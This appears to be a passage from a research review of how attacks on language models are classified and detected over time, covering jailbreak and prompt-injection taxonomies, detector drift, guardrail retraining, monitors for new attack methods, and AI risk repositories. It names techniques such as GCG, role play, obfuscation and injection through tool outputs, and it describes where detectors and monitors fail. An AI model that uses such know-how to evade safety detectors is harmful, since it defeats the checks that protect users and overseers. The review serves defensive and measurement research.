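Of the taxonomy's 507 leaves, 316 cover jailbreaking, 47 prompt injection, 35 information disclosure, 26 service disruption and 6 manipulation of the model's text generation. The remaining 77 cover methods of finding attacks, which the team classifies separately from the attacks themselves. Only 401 leaves contain an attack from the collection. Iyer and colleagues wrote the other 106 in advance, for attacks they knew from elsewhere or could foresee. One is for instructions hidden in a calendar invitation. None of the 932 papers mentioned such an attack,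 but Damianakis and Psounis list one in another paper from 2026, so at least one of these placeholders already has an example.

The large gap between jailbreaking and prompt injection depends partly on definitions. Iyer and colleagues call an attack prompt injection only if the instructions arrive through outside data. Damianakis and Psounis also count instructions a user types to override the developer's. OWASP's 2025 list treats jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. A user who tells a customer service bot to ignore its instructions is therefore jailbreaking it under the first definition and performing prompt injection under the other two.

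Iyer and colleagues also arranged the leaves in a matrix to check how much of the subject is tested by benchmarks. Its four rows are the attacker's targets, taken from STRIDE, a checklist of threats to ordinary software from the late 1990s. STRIDE stands for spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. The researchers left out spoofing and repudiation as irrelevant to attacks on a finished model. They counted getting around safety training as tampering, and taking over a system or its tools as elevation of privilege.

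The six columns are techniques, each defined by the defence it gets past. Instructional attacks exploit a model's failure to rank instructions. Persuasion gets past safety training, and obfuscation gets past input filters. Cross-modal attacks use images or sound to avoid safeguards designed for text. Indirect injection crosses the boundary between trusted and outside content. The last column covers attacks on the model's internal workings. The table gives the number of leaves in each cell.

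| Target | Instructional | Persuasion | Obfuscation | Cross-modal | Indirect injection | Model internals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety bypass | 78 | 108 | 125 | 53 | 0 | 13 | 377 |
| System and tool hijacking | 9 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 45 | 0 | 68 |
| Information exfiltration | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 13 | 35 |
| Service disruption | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 | 27 |
| Total | 110 | 122 | 132 | 61 | 49 | 33 | 507 |

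Like MITRE's tactics, the rows describe aims older than language models, and new attacks fit into them easily. For example, researchers have made reasoning models produce up to 46 times as much reasoning text while still answering correctly. Reasoning models were not in wide use in 2023, but this attack is still denial of service. The columns depend more on what systems can do. Cross-modal attacks require a model that accepts images or sound, and indirect injection requires one that reads outside content.

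A cell may be empty because its attacks were classified elsewhere. The cell for stealing information through indirect injection has no leaves, which Iyer and colleagues describe as a gap in the papers they collected. But two well-known benchmarks test this attack, and the salary file in the opening example was stolen this way. Such thefts were probably classified as hijacking. An attack counts as a safety bypass if it succeeds when the model writes something harmful, and as hijacking if it succeeds when the model takes an action, such as emailing a file.

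### How many of the new attacks needed a new category?

Iyer and colleagues define the novelty rate as the share of mentions in which a paper presents the attack as its own. The table gives their counts for each half-year. The last column, new attacks per paper, can be calculated from the others.

| Period | Papers with attacks | Mentions | Presented as new | Novelty rate | New attacks per paper |
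|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 3 | 21 | 11 | 52.4% | 3.7 |
| Late 2023 | 42 | 253 | 68 | 26.9% | 1.6 |
| Early 2024 | 74 | 528 | 101 | 19.1% | 1.4 |
| Late 2024 | 120 | 969 | 142 | 14.7% | 1.2 |
| Early 2025 | 183 | 1,397 | 235 | 16.8% | 1.3 |
| Late 2025 | 182 | 1,446 | 259 | 17.9% | 1.4 |
| Early 2026 | 259 | 1,752 | 357 | 20.4% | 1.4 |

Excluding the first period, which has only three papers, the rate peaked at 26.9% in late 2023. Iyer and colleagues describe it as stabilising at about 18% after that, but it fell to 14.7% and then rose in each of the next three periods. Invention slowed less than the early fall suggests, because mentions include older attacks that a paper cites or uses for comparison, and by 2024 there were many more of these to discuss. About half of the fall between late 2023 and late 2024 came from papers mentioning more attacks each. New attacks per paper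 dropped from 1.6 to 1.2, then rose to 1.4.

An attack can be new without needing a new category, so the 18% figure doesn't establish that about a fifth of newly reported attacks extend the taxonomy, as Iyer and colleagues take it to. Judging by their other numbers, most new attacks seem not to have needed a new category. After checking for false claims, they counted 1,133 of the 2,521 groups as new. At most 41 of these failed to match a leaf, which leaves about 1,090 new attacks in no more than 401 leaves. Each leaf can have only one first attack, so at least 690 of those 1,090 (63%) went into a leaf that already had one.

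This figure is a minimum, but it depends on how finely the team divided the subject. Sixty leaves contain ten or more attacks each. The largest, for images altered to mislead a model, has 126, and Iyer and colleagues recommend splitting it into four. Dividing the leaves more finely would turn some variants into new categories. The top level would probably stay the same, because the splits the team suggests for its largest leaves would not fill any empty cell in the matrix.

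The distribution of attacks across the four targets has changed more than the list of targets. From late 2023 to early 2026, the share of distinct attacks aimed at safety bypass fell from 92% to 74%, while hijacking of systems and tools rose from 5% to 16%. Information exfiltration and service disruption together grew from about 3% to 10%. The number of attacks rose for all four targets, so researchers kept working on jailbreaks while adding work on agents and running costs as these became more important. These figures cover published attacks and don't measure what criminals were doing.

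### One attack with 29 names

Papers use different names for the same attack, which makes the literature look more varied than it is. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), published in 2023, uses a model's internal signals to find a string of apparently meaningless characters that makes the model comply. Iyer and colleagues found GCG under 29 names in 376 papers and AutoDAN, another automated method, under 11 names in 259 papers, so a count by name would list these two attacks as 40.

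Taxonomies differ in whether they classify an attack's method or the text it produces. Xu and colleagues file GCG under logprob-based attacks because of how it searches, while PIAtlas files the resulting string under Obfuscation. Iyer and colleagues classify both, putting the search method in one part of their taxonomy and the string in the obfuscation column of their matrix.

It is harder to say how much naming inflates the novelty rate. The drop from 6,366 mentions to 2,521 groups doesn't measure this, because many of the merged mentions came from different papers citing the same attack by the same name. Iyer and colleagues reviewed 76 doubtful claims of novelty and corrected 33. Fifteen of these were general terms that Gemini had misclassified as attacks, nine were duplicates within one paper, and four were different attacks with the same name. Only five were rediscoveries of attacks described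 in earlier papers. But the check could catch a false claim only if another source contradicted it, so an old attack with a completely new name could easily have passed. The team therefore treats 1,133 as an upper limit.

### How far to trust the trends

An expert checked 13 papers and found that all 76 attacks Gemini had extracted were real, but that it had missed nine others, all lesser known. If Gemini tends to overlook obscure attacks, the true novelty rate could be higher than 18%. The omissions are unlikely to have caused the recent rise, since they would tend to leave new attacks out of the count.

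Classification is more reliable for broad categories than for narrow ones. When two experts independently classified 115 attacks, they chose the same leaf 70% of the time and the same cell of the matrix 86% of the time. Labels from a second language model, Claude Opus 4.6, matched Gemini's on the leaf for 63% of 200 attacks, on the cell for 80.5% and on the row for 94.5%. The shift from safety bypass to hijacking depends only on rows, so it is among the more reliable findings and much stronger than a claim about the growth of a single leaf would be.

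The collection is a bigger problem. It has three papers from early 2023 and 305 from early 2026, counting those without attacks. Even the late 2023 baseline has only 253 mentions, so the 5% share for hijacking represents at most 13 distinct attacks. The database also doesn't publish its rules for including papers. When Iyer and colleagues checked it against another survey, it contained only eight of the 26 relevant attack papers. The techniques from the other 18 appeared in the taxonomy because papers in the collection cited them. This suggests that the list of techniques is fairly complete, but it is weaker evidence that the shares are accurate, since they depend on which papers the database included.

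Iyer and colleagues chose the top-level categories in 2026, after seeing the attacks. They adjusted the boundaries until every category had its own defence and no leaf seemed to belong in two, and they describe the result as a set of design choices. Attacks from 2023 to 2026 should therefore be expected to fit. Of the 2,521 groups, 161 matched no leaf, but the team judged that none of these was a type of attack missing from the taxonomy. A stricter test would be to build categories from the 2023 papers alone and then try to place the 2026 attacks in them. The released records give the period and category of each attack, so other researchers could attempt this, though the starting list would be short because only 45 of the papers are from 2023.

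## Detectors trained on old attacks and tested on later ones

The definition of a jailbreak has barely changed since 2023, but the inputs that fit it have changed. One way to measure that change is to train a detector on jailbreaks from one period and test it on later ones without updating it. If the detector misses a larger share of the later jailbreaks, that suggests the category has drifted in ways that matter for defence.

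For a fair comparison, researchers have to hold steady the false positive rate, which is the share of harmless prompts that a detector wrongly flags. A detector gives each prompt a score and flags those above a threshold, so with a lower threshold it misses fewer attacks but blocks more harmless prompts. A service that receives a million harmless prompts a day would wrongly flag 10,000 of them at a rate of 1%, and 1,000 at 0.1%.

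### Ten months of jailbreaks from 2023

Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, ran this test on 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. They trained a small language model to detect jailbreaks using the first month of data and did not update it. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. The decline looks smaller at a false positive rate of 1%, where the model missed 2.5% of jailbreaks in the final month.

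They also tried retraining the detector every week on its own labels, with no human labels after the first month. Over the whole period, this cut the share of jailbreaks it missed from about 4% to 0.3% at a false positive rate of 0.1%, and from 2.0% to 0.2% at a false positive rate of 1%. Retraining with correct human labels did no better. The method worked because each week's jailbreaks looked enough like the previous week's for the old detector to label them correctly. But it needed enough human labels at the start. With one week of human labels and monthly retraining, the detector missed 4.4% at a false positive rate of 0.3%, almost the same as the 4.5% it missed with no retraining.

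Jailbreaks drifted fairly slowly in 2023, but the timeline is partly simulated. About 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks come from 76 exploits on a website where people shared and voted on them. Piet and colleagues sampled ten exploits a day, favouring those with many or fast-rising votes, and paired them with different harmful requests. Popular old exploits therefore kept appearing in later months, which probably made the drift look smaller than it would among new exploits alone.

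The data also cover only single-message attacks that were written by hand, work with many different requests, and weren't designed to evade the detector. Attacks that unfold over several messages may drift at a different speed. The detector had only two labels, jailbreak and harmless, so the rise in missed attacks can't show whether any list of jailbreak types was right or needed a new entry.

### Recognising a jailbreak by its effect

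Piet and colleagues' second method, active monitoring, classifies a prompt by its effect on a model instead of its wording. It starts with prompts that drew a harmful reply. A language model separates the harmful request from the text around it. The monitor then puts ten other requests into that text, each for a different kind of harm, and sends the resulting prompts to a test model. If the replies contain at least five kinds of harm, the surrounding text counts as a jailbreak.

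At a false positive rate of 1%, the monitor caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced a harmful reply and 81.5% of all attempts, while the retrained detector caught 99.8%. But the monitor's performance didn't decline over the ten months, and it did much better than the retrained detector on two automated attacks that were absent from the training data. At a false positive rate of about 1%, it caught 51% of successful AutoDAN attacks and 79% of successful GCG attacks. The retrained detector caught 10% and 14%, but Piet and colleagues don't give a false positive rate for those figures.

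GCG's strings of meaningless characters look nothing like the role plays that people shared in 2023, but they have the same effect on a model, and the monitor checks only for that effect. Relying on the effect also made it miss more jailbreaks overall. It has nothing to observe if the model refuses or if the request is too mild for the harm filter to flag. It also misses jailbreaks written for one particular request, because they stop working when the monitor substitutes another.

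A definition by effect can therefore cover new methods without revision, while a definition by form needs new examples or a new entry. But the effect depends on the model. A prompt that works on Mistral-7B, the test model here, may fail on a better-defended one, so the same text could be a jailbreak against one year's models but not the next year's. The monitor also checks replies against a list of harms, and it would miss any harm not on the list. An effect is visible only after the model has replied, so a developer who wants to block an attack beforehand still has to describe what the attack looks like.

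### A guardrail frozen in March 2026

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a much more recent test with real traffic. On 30 March 2026, the security company Sangfor deployed a guardrail, a small model that screens users' questions and a chatbot's replies. By June, the company had found 15 kinds of threat that it needed to add to the guardrail. Ming and colleagues tested the March version on six of them, then retrained it for each in turn. The table gives F1 scores, a type of F-measure, out of 100.

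| Threat | What was new to the guardrail | March version | After retraining for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in classical Chinese | Form | 72.7 | 96.7 |
| Role play | Form | 84.1 | 98.4 |
| Requests in mathematical symbols | Form | 58.0 | 97.0 |
| Misinformation about territorial sovereignty | Harm | 21.6 | 99.0 |
| Misinformation that could cause physical harm | Harm | 61.0 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | Harm | 52.4 | 98.6 |

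Detectors with the same F1 score can have different false positive rates, and the March version's errors differed by threat. For gambling, it caught 42.6% of harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 17.8% of harmless ones. For role play, it caught 97.4% of harmful prompts but wrongly flagged 66.9% of harmless ones, a problem that a test counting only misses would not have detected. After retraining, the detector caught 97.7% of harmful role-play prompts and wrongly flagged 1.7% of harmless ones.

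These scores don't estimate how much the guardrail's protection declined overall, because Ming and colleagues chose threats that had already got past it. They do give some evidence about categories, which JailbreaksOverTime can't, because three of the six threats were harms that the guardrail's training hadn't covered. But none of those three is clearly a new kind of failure. Gambling, for example, existed long before chatbots, and Ming and colleagues give the example of a bank reporting gambling requests in its own traffic. The guardrail didn't cover everything that bank needed, whether or not models had gained new abilities. Role play, one of the supposedly novel techniques, was already in the 2023 lists.

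New harms can also be harder to notice than new techniques. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a guardrail that adapts to unfamiliar-looking prompts in a median of two update steps. When Ming and colleagues tested it on the six threats, neither kind of misinformation triggered it, because the prompts looked ordinary. Monitoring for unfamiliar prompts can reveal a new technique, but people may not notice that a hazard category is missing until someone decides that some ordinary-looking text is harmful.

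### The same attack in a tool's output

Prompt injection has also changed as models have moved from reading documents to using tools. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested fifteen detectors released between 2023 and 2026. At a false positive rate of 1%, one of them, PIGuard, caught 95.1% of the injections in BIPIA, a benchmark of emails, tables and code. It caught 2.1% of those in AgentDojo, where the injections are in records returned by an agent's tools, such as calendar entries. Both sets are indirect prompt injections, which most taxonomies would put in the same category.

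PIGuard's training data included 1,116 inputs from BIPIA, which explains much of the gap. The training data also included 53 of the 62 attack instructions in a third collection, but only as short prompts. Liu placed all 62 inside tool outputs. At a false positive rate of 1%, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs with instructions it had trained on and 55.8% of those with instructions it hadn't. Training on an attack's wording didn't help when the surrounding text was unfamiliar. A taxonomy like PIAtlas, which sorts attacks by the attacker's text alone, would classify an instruction the same way in a short prompt and in a tool output.

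The detectors' release dates fit this explanation. All six from 2023 and 2024 caught less than 28% of the AgentDojo injections at a false positive rate of 1%, while three of the four from 2026 caught more than 72%. The best of the three, from Horizon-Labs, was trained on inputs like the ones agents read and caught 82.2%. But a recent release didn't guarantee good detection, since one of those three caught only 15.2% on a second agent benchmark at the same false positive rate. All of these attacks were fixed in advance, so an attacker who adapted to a detector would probably evade it more often.

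### How ordinary tests hide the problem

A developer who tests a detector on a random sample from the same dataset as its training data is unlikely to see how it performs on later attacks. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) reports 100% accuracy on such a sample, but 70.1% of the test prompts began with the same 50 characters as a training prompt.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much ordinary tests overstate detector performance. He collected 18 datasets, held out one source at a time and trained a detector on the rest. He compared results by AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random attack above a random harmless prompt. Across four language models, AUC was 0.080 to 0.165 lower on held-out sources than in ordinary tests. On Llama-3.1-8B, it fell from 0.996 to 0.912. He split the data by source, not date, so the drop doesn't measure drift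 over time. It is still relevant because later attacks also come from sources a detector hasn't seen.

A detector can have an excellent AUC and still be nearly useless at a tolerable false positive rate, because AUC doesn't depend on a threshold. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) used twelve jailbreak families to test four detectors that read a model's internal signals. At a false positive rate of 1%, none caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average, although the highest average AUC was 0.962. In one case, detection of a family that adds a suffix to the request rose from 11.4% to 100% when the false positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. Someone who compared results from two different years without checking the false positive rate could mistake a small change in threshold for a major change in attacks.

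Adding examples of a new attack can also make a detector worse at recognising older ones. Tehabsim and colleagues added examples of the suffix family to one detector's reference data and reset its threshold for a 5% false positive rate. On Llama-3, detection of that family rose from 0.2% to 100%, but average detection of the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, average detection of the other eleven fell from 47.2% to 9.5%, and detection of the suffix family fell too. Ming and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by retraining from the base model on data saved for every past threat, which takes more computation as the number of threats grows.

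### Noticing that an attack is new

In *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026) tried to automate noticing that a new attack method has appeared, which has to happen before any of these updates. They used eleven attack methods and withheld one at a time. Their monitors compare the target model's internal representation of each incoming attack with those from the known methods, and raise an alarm when no known method explains the recent prompts. This is close to an automatic test for cases that belong under "other".

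Qian and colleagues set the thresholds so that no more than 1% of trial streams from a single known method raised an alarm. A monitor that uses only the last twelve prompts then detected 45.8% of the switches to a hidden method, and one that accumulates evidence over the whole stream detected 64.8%. The 1% isn't comparable with the false positive rates above, because the streams contained only attacks, so a false alarm means mistaking a known attack for a new one.

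The hidden methods closest to a known method were the hardest to notice, with a correlation of 0.98 between distance and detection across the eleven. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) found the opposite pattern when the task was to recognise an attack. Its classifiers did almost perfectly on held-out jailbreak types that resembled the training data, and worst on "Ethical Appeal", the most distinctive type. These results are compatible, because a close variant is easy to recognise as an attack but hard to recognise as new. A monitor for new methods is therefore least likely to detect gradual change inside an old category, which is the kind of change Piet and colleagues found.

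The monitors still improved existing defences in a replay of recorded attacks on Llama-2. Prompt Guard 2, a detector from Meta, blocked 30.4% of the attacks that had originally succeeded, and 40.0% when combined with the better monitor. The higher figure is based on the assumption that a stricter review would stop every prompt after an alarm. The streams contained no harmless prompts, so the effect on ordinary users is unknown.

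### Does a taxonomy help a detector?

A detector that reads instructions could be given the categories directly, as with OpenAI's policy-reading classifiers. Giarrusso and colleagues tested this with GPT-5 on 91 dialogues in which a jailbreak had succeeded. GPT-5 recognised 65.9% of them as jailbreak attempts without the taxonomy, and 78.0% when its instructions included the seven families and their subcategories. With the taxonomy, it caught 13 dialogues it had previously missed and missed two it had previously caught. If the taxonomy made no difference, a split this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time.

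But the test included no harmless dialogues, so it couldn't measure a false positive rate. A detector that called everything a jailbreak would have scored 100%, and a long list of attack techniques might simply make a model more likely to call any dialogue a jailbreak. A second experiment gives this explanation some support. When GPT-5 had to name the techniques in each dialogue, the taxonomy raised its average recall of the correct families only from 0.22 to 0.26. It still missed about three quarters of them, so better classification may not explain much of the improvement in the first experiment.

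Giarrusso and colleagues had also refined the taxonomy on the collection these dialogues came from, so the test favored its categories more than a test on later attacks would. A more informative experiment would give the same model a taxonomy from 2023 and then one from 2026, and compare how many new attacks it detects with each at the same false positive rate.

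## Sorting collected risks and incidents into fixed categories

Tests of detectors measure how much the cases inside a category have changed, but they can't reveal cases that fall outside every category on a list. To find those, someone has to keep collecting cases and sorting them into categories that stay the same. Several groups have done this, some with risks that researchers or companies have described and others with incidents that have already happened.

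### The MIT AI Risk Repository

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) describes a public database of AI risks maintained by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland. The researchers look for documents that classify the risks of AI, record each category and subcategory as a separate risk, and sort these risks into seven domains, such as "Misinformation" and "Privacy & security", which are divided into subdomains. The first public version, released in August 2024, had 777 risks from 43 documents. By December 2025 there were 1,725 risks from 74 documents, but the seven domains were the same and only one subdomain had been added to the original 23, for risks that arise when several AI systems interact.

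The team began with Weidinger and colleagues' 2022 taxonomy of language model risks. They sorted a batch of risks, changed the taxonomy where it failed, and repeated the process.

| Stage | Risks examined so far | Domains | Subdomains | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting taxonomy | 0 | 6 | 20 | None |
| After the first round | 100 | 7 | 24 | New domain for failures of the AI system itself; new subdomains for security attacks, races between developers and failures of governance |
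| After the second round | 200 | 7 | 22 | Labels reworded to cover more than language models; autonomous weapons lose their own subdomain |
| After the third round | 777 | 7 | 23 | Dangerous capabilities split from goals that conflict with human ones |
| December 2025 | 1,725 | 7 | 24 | Multi-agent risks added |

After the second round, Slattery and colleagues reworded the categories to cover a system's decisions and actions as well as the text it produces. They did this because some of their documents dealt with other kinds of AI, but the change probably also spared them a larger revision when agents became common.

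Most of the changes came from the first 200 risks. The other 1,525 led to one split and one addition.

### How new were the later risks?

The taxonomy was certain to cover the first 777 risks well, because the team kept changing it until they fitted. The 948 risks added later are a better test, and they led to only one new subdomain. Slattery and colleagues gave subdomains even to subjects that few of the 74 documents discuss, such as multi-agent risks (about five documents) and the welfare of AI systems (two). If the later documents had raised another subject that fitted nowhere, the team would probably have added a subdomain for it.

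However, the later risks were less new than their dates in the database suggest. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) lists the nine documents that the team added in December 2025, and five of them date from 2023 or 2024. The team also excludes documents that cover only one kind of risk, one industry or one product. A new failure mode will probably appear first in a document of that kind, and people may already have assigned it to a familiar category by the time it reaches a general list of risks.

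Slattery and colleagues sorted 87% of the 1,725 risks into domains. The remaining 219 were too vague to sort or didn't meet the team's definition of a risk, so they don't count as risks that fit no domain. The domains have no "other" option, but the team's second taxonomy, which sorts the same risks by cause, does. Of the risks sorted by cause, 21% went under "other" for whether a person or an AI system was responsible, and 25% for whether the risk arises before or after deployment. Many of these cases were ambiguous in the original documents. Kumar and colleagues' registry of agent incidents had a similar difference between two ways of sorting the same cases.

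A single person sorted each risk, and Slattery and colleagues have not tested whether people outside the team would sort the risks the same way. This matters for coverage because someone who knows the categories well can usually fit an awkward case into one of them.

The Repository is also stable partly because it combines lists from many documents. The average document covered eight of the 24 subdomains, and none covered more than 20. If one author overlooked a subject in 2023, another had often included it. A company that adopted only one of these documents would have had far more gaps to fill later.

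In *Repository Updates* (2024), the MIT AI Risk Initiative planned quarterly updates to its repository for 2025, including changes to the definitions of risks, but it released only two that year. In August 2026, it still listed the December 2025 version as the latest.

### Categories that fit almost anything

The Repository's domains are broad, which makes high coverage easier to achieve. La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026) tested the domains in *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, a study of AI agents at work. They asked 26 people in software engineering, data science, design, healthcare and finance to classify five workplace risks each. Participants classified each risk once with each of three taxonomies: the Repository's seven domains, the 12 categories of generative AI risks from Li and colleagues (2025), and the study's own 15 categories. They could also answer that no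 category fitted.

Participants found a category for between 125 and 127 of the 130 cases with each of the three taxonomies. But when they used the Repository's domains, 52% of their answers were "AI system safety, failures, and limitations". One participant, a family doctor, was classifying a case in which a patient might be prescribed the wrong drug, and felt that the Repository's taxonomy emphasised the technical fault over the danger to the patient.

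The concentration of 52% of answers in one domain is a weakness, but a smaller one than it seems. If the other answers were spread evenly over the remaining six domains, the label would still carry about 2.2 bits of information, out of a maximum of 2.8 for seven categories. The Repository's subdomains also divide the overused domain further, separating systems that perform badly from systems that pursue their own goals. La Malfa and colleagues' taxonomy is lopsided too, with two of its 15 categories holding 51.9% of the scenarios they generated while building it. The test also favoured their taxonomy, because they had designed it for agents at work and all the cases concerned such agents.

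The auditing company Eticas criticises the Repository on different grounds. In *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) point out that the Repository lists the same idea several times when it appears in several documents. They add that it mixes causes with harms, counting both a lack of diversity in development teams and discriminatory outcomes as risks. They accept this as a consequence of a comprehensive review, but consider the result too large for planning an audit.

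These criticisms concern the database more than its domains, but they weaken the evidence about how well the domains cover AI risks. If 40 documents list leaks of personal data, sorting all 40 entries into the privacy domain tests the taxonomy only once. The taxonomy has therefore been tested on far fewer than 1,725 distinct risks, though nobody has counted how many.

Eticas has retired a smaller share of the broad categories in its own taxonomy than of the narrow ones. By July 2026, when the taxonomy had reached version 3.0.0, Eticas had retired one of 11 top-level categories (9%) and 25 of 95 subcategories (26%). The difference fits the expectation that broad categories last longer, but with only 11 top-level categories, it could easily be chance. Some of the retirements were mergers. For example, the subcategory for leaks of personal data became a broader one that also covers confidential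 business information.

### Looking for gaps in older classifications

La Malfa and colleagues also checked whether ten existing classifications, including the Repository, had an equivalent for each of their 15 categories. To build those categories, they had GPT-4o-mini write 8,356 risk scenarios for 2,078 tasks from a US government database of occupations. They added 222 workplace incidents and 11 failures from a red-teaming study. Then they sorted all of these into Li and colleagues' taxonomy and created new categories and subcategories for what didn't fit.

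The older classifications covered harms to people well. Nine of the ten had a full match for discrimination, and seven had one for physical harm. None had a full match for operational or strategic failures, which harm the organisation that uses the agent, and eight had nothing on operational failures. Only two had a full match for erroneous actions, such as misreading a situation or giving bad advice.

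La Malfa and colleagues rightly conclude that the older classifications weren't designed for agents in workplaces, but the older lists may still be able to hold the cases. If an agent misreads a stock record and a factory runs out of parts, someone using the Repository could file this under "Lack of capability or robustness". That category describes the fault, while La Malfa and colleagues' category describes what happened to the firm. The gap exists because most of the older lists weren't written to record companies' losses, not because AI gained new abilities. Ordinary software could halt a factory long before AI agents existed.

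Results like these depend heavily on who does the matching. La Malfa and colleagues describe the Repository as built for agentic systems, although it covers all kinds of AI, and give it a full match for manipulation by agents. Galdon Clavell and colleagues found no match in the Repository for their category of agentic AI, although half of that category's sub-groups concern multi-agent systems and the Repository has a subdomain for multi-agent risks. They prefer reporting a gap to reporting a weak match, which is sensible for auditors, but another team could have reported better coverage from the same two lists.

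Even the subdomain numbers differ between sources, which can mislead someone building a crosswalk. In Slattery and colleagues' paper, subdomain 4.2 is cyberattacks and weapons and 4.3 is fraud. On the Repository's website, described in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, the two numbers are swapped.

Galdon Clavell and colleagues point out that a team can't discover a category it lacks by looking for its own categories in other people's lists. It has to start with someone else's complete list and check each item against its own. They did this with the 12 risk areas in NIST's 2024 profile for generative AI and found that their taxonomy directly covered seven, partly covered four and had no category for intellectual property. La Malfa and colleagues only looked for their own categories in the ten older classifications, so they could find gaps in those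 classifications but not in their own.

### Letting a model invent the labels

Another way to find missing categories is to label cases without a preset list. Jaworski and Sutton (2026), in *The AI Risk Observatory*, used a language model to read 9,821 annual reports that UK listed companies published between 2020 and early 2026. The model sorted each mention of AI risk into one or more of ten fixed categories, such as cybersecurity and effects on the workforce. As a check, the researchers also had the model create its own labels for 100 mentions.

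The model produced usable answers for 96 mentions and gave them 107 different labels. Many were near-duplicates, such as one for exposure to AI fraud and another for generative AI fraud risk. Jaworski and Sutton merged the labels by hand into eight themes. Six themes matched fixed categories, and the other two, data governance and model ethics, were close to existing ones. They found no sign of a missing category.

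The check was too small to rule out a new kind of risk. A sample of 96 has about a 5% chance of missing a kind of risk that makes up 3% of mentions, and about a 38% chance of missing one that makes up 1%. New kinds of risk are usually rare at first, so this check is most likely to miss them. Jaworski and Sutton also wrote the ten categories before they merged the labels, which may have made them more likely to see themes that matched.

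Four of the ten fixed categories never appeared as themes, including operational and technical failure. With the fixed list, the model had assigned that category to 24.2% of all reports from 2025, which is more than half of the reports that mentioned AI risk. A risk that common should have appeared in the 96 mentions. Perhaps those cases ended up under data governance or model ethics, or perhaps the fixed list led the model to apply that label to passages that barely mentioned operational risks. On a sample that a person had also labelled, the overlap between the model's risk categories and the reference labels averaged 0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement. Jaworski and Sutton attribute much of the gap to the model assigning more labels, often valid ones.

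The annual reports allow a rough version of a stricter test, which is to build a list from old cases and apply it to later ones. Only one report from 2020 mentioned misinformation or deepfakes as an AI risk, and none mentioned environmental damage or national security. A list based on those reports would probably have lacked all three categories. By 2025, 10.4% of reports mentioned misinformation or deepfakes, 2.9% mentioned environmental damage and 2.7% mentioned national security. The other seven categories were already in use in 2020 and were still more common than environmental damage and national security in 2025.

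Those three subjects were already known in 2020, so a well-read author could have included them, but companies only later began to think the risks applied to them. Generative AI made convincing fakes cheap to make, a clear case of a new ability filling a category that had been almost empty.

Jaworski and Sutton could follow these trends only because the categories stayed fixed. If the model had generated new labels each year, they would have had to merge hundreds of near-duplicates before comparing one year with the next.

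### OWASP's votes and incidents

Described risks depend on what authors expect or companies choose to mention, so incidents, where something has actually gone wrong, are a harder test of a taxonomy. For the 2026 edition of its list for language model applications, OWASP gathered 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI, according to the security company ReversingLabs. Automatic classifiers identified 6,639 of them (86%) as detailed enough to sort. A detailed record can still fit none of the ten entries, so the 86% doesn't measure how much the list covers.

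Steve Wilson, who co-chairs the OWASP project, told ReversingLabs that this was the first time in three years that the project had enough data to influence the ranking. Sensitive information disclosure, which came second overall, ranked similarly in the incident data and the practitioners' votes. Two other entries ranked very differently in the two sources. Prompt injection came first overall but would have missed the top ten on incidents alone. Misinformation was among the most common risks in the incident records, but practitioners ranked it low and it finished seventh.

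OWASP gave the votes three quarters of the weight so that one noisy year of incident data wouldn't override its practitioners' judgement. The incident data got the other quarter, which was meant to be enough to move an entry when opinion and evidence differed widely. Suppose, for illustration, that votes and incidents are each scored from 0 to 1. A risk with a perfect vote score and no incidents would score 0.75, and a risk with a perfect incident score could beat it only with a vote score above 0.67. With equal weights, any vote score above zero would be enough. So under OWASP's weights, incident records could hardly have displaced a risk that practitioners were nearly unanimous about.

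But the raw count wouldn't have been a neutral alternative, because it depends on what each database collects. Vulnerability databases mostly record flaws in products that many organisations use. If an attacker tricks an assistant that a firm built for its own staff, there may be no product to list. Databases of AI harms rely on public reports, which are more likely to cover a chatbot that invents legal cases than an email that a company blocked.

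Misinformation is a result that a user or journalist can see, while prompt injection is a technique that often takes an investigation to establish. In the example of the stolen salary file, the first public report would probably say that an AI assistant had leaked the data. A classifier would then file the incident under sensitive information disclosure and not count it as prompt injection. Incident data is therefore likely to undercount categories named for techniques.

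Automatic sorting can distort rare categories further. Jaworski and Sutton tested their model on a validation sample of 474 passages. It labelled 40 as describing a harm that AI had already caused, and all 40 labels were wrong, so they checked every such label in the full collection by hand. OWASP's classifiers had a different task and may have been much more accurate, but a category with few true cases needs this kind of check before anyone concludes much from its size.

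### Why are there so few prompt injection incidents?

Infosecurity Magazine quotes OWASP's explanation for the low count: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database".

This explanation may be right, but OWASP could defend the top ranking whatever the count was, by treating many incidents as evidence of a serious risk and few as evidence that defences were working. A low count has at least two other possible explanations. Attackers may seldom try prompt injection because easier methods are available, or their attacks may succeed without anyone noticing or reporting them.

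Companies' own logs would help to determine whether the count is low because defences work or because attackers seldom try. The logs should contain many serious but failed attempts if defences are the reason, and few attempts of any kind if attackers seldom try. They would have to separate real attacks from tests by the companies' own security staff, which could otherwise account for most of the attempts.

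Researchers could also compare organisations with strong and weak defences. OWASP's explanation is about mature security teams, so it implies that successful injections should be much more common, per system in use, among small firms and hobbyists with weak defences. Testing this would require counting the systems in each group as well as the incidents, and the public databases record only incidents.

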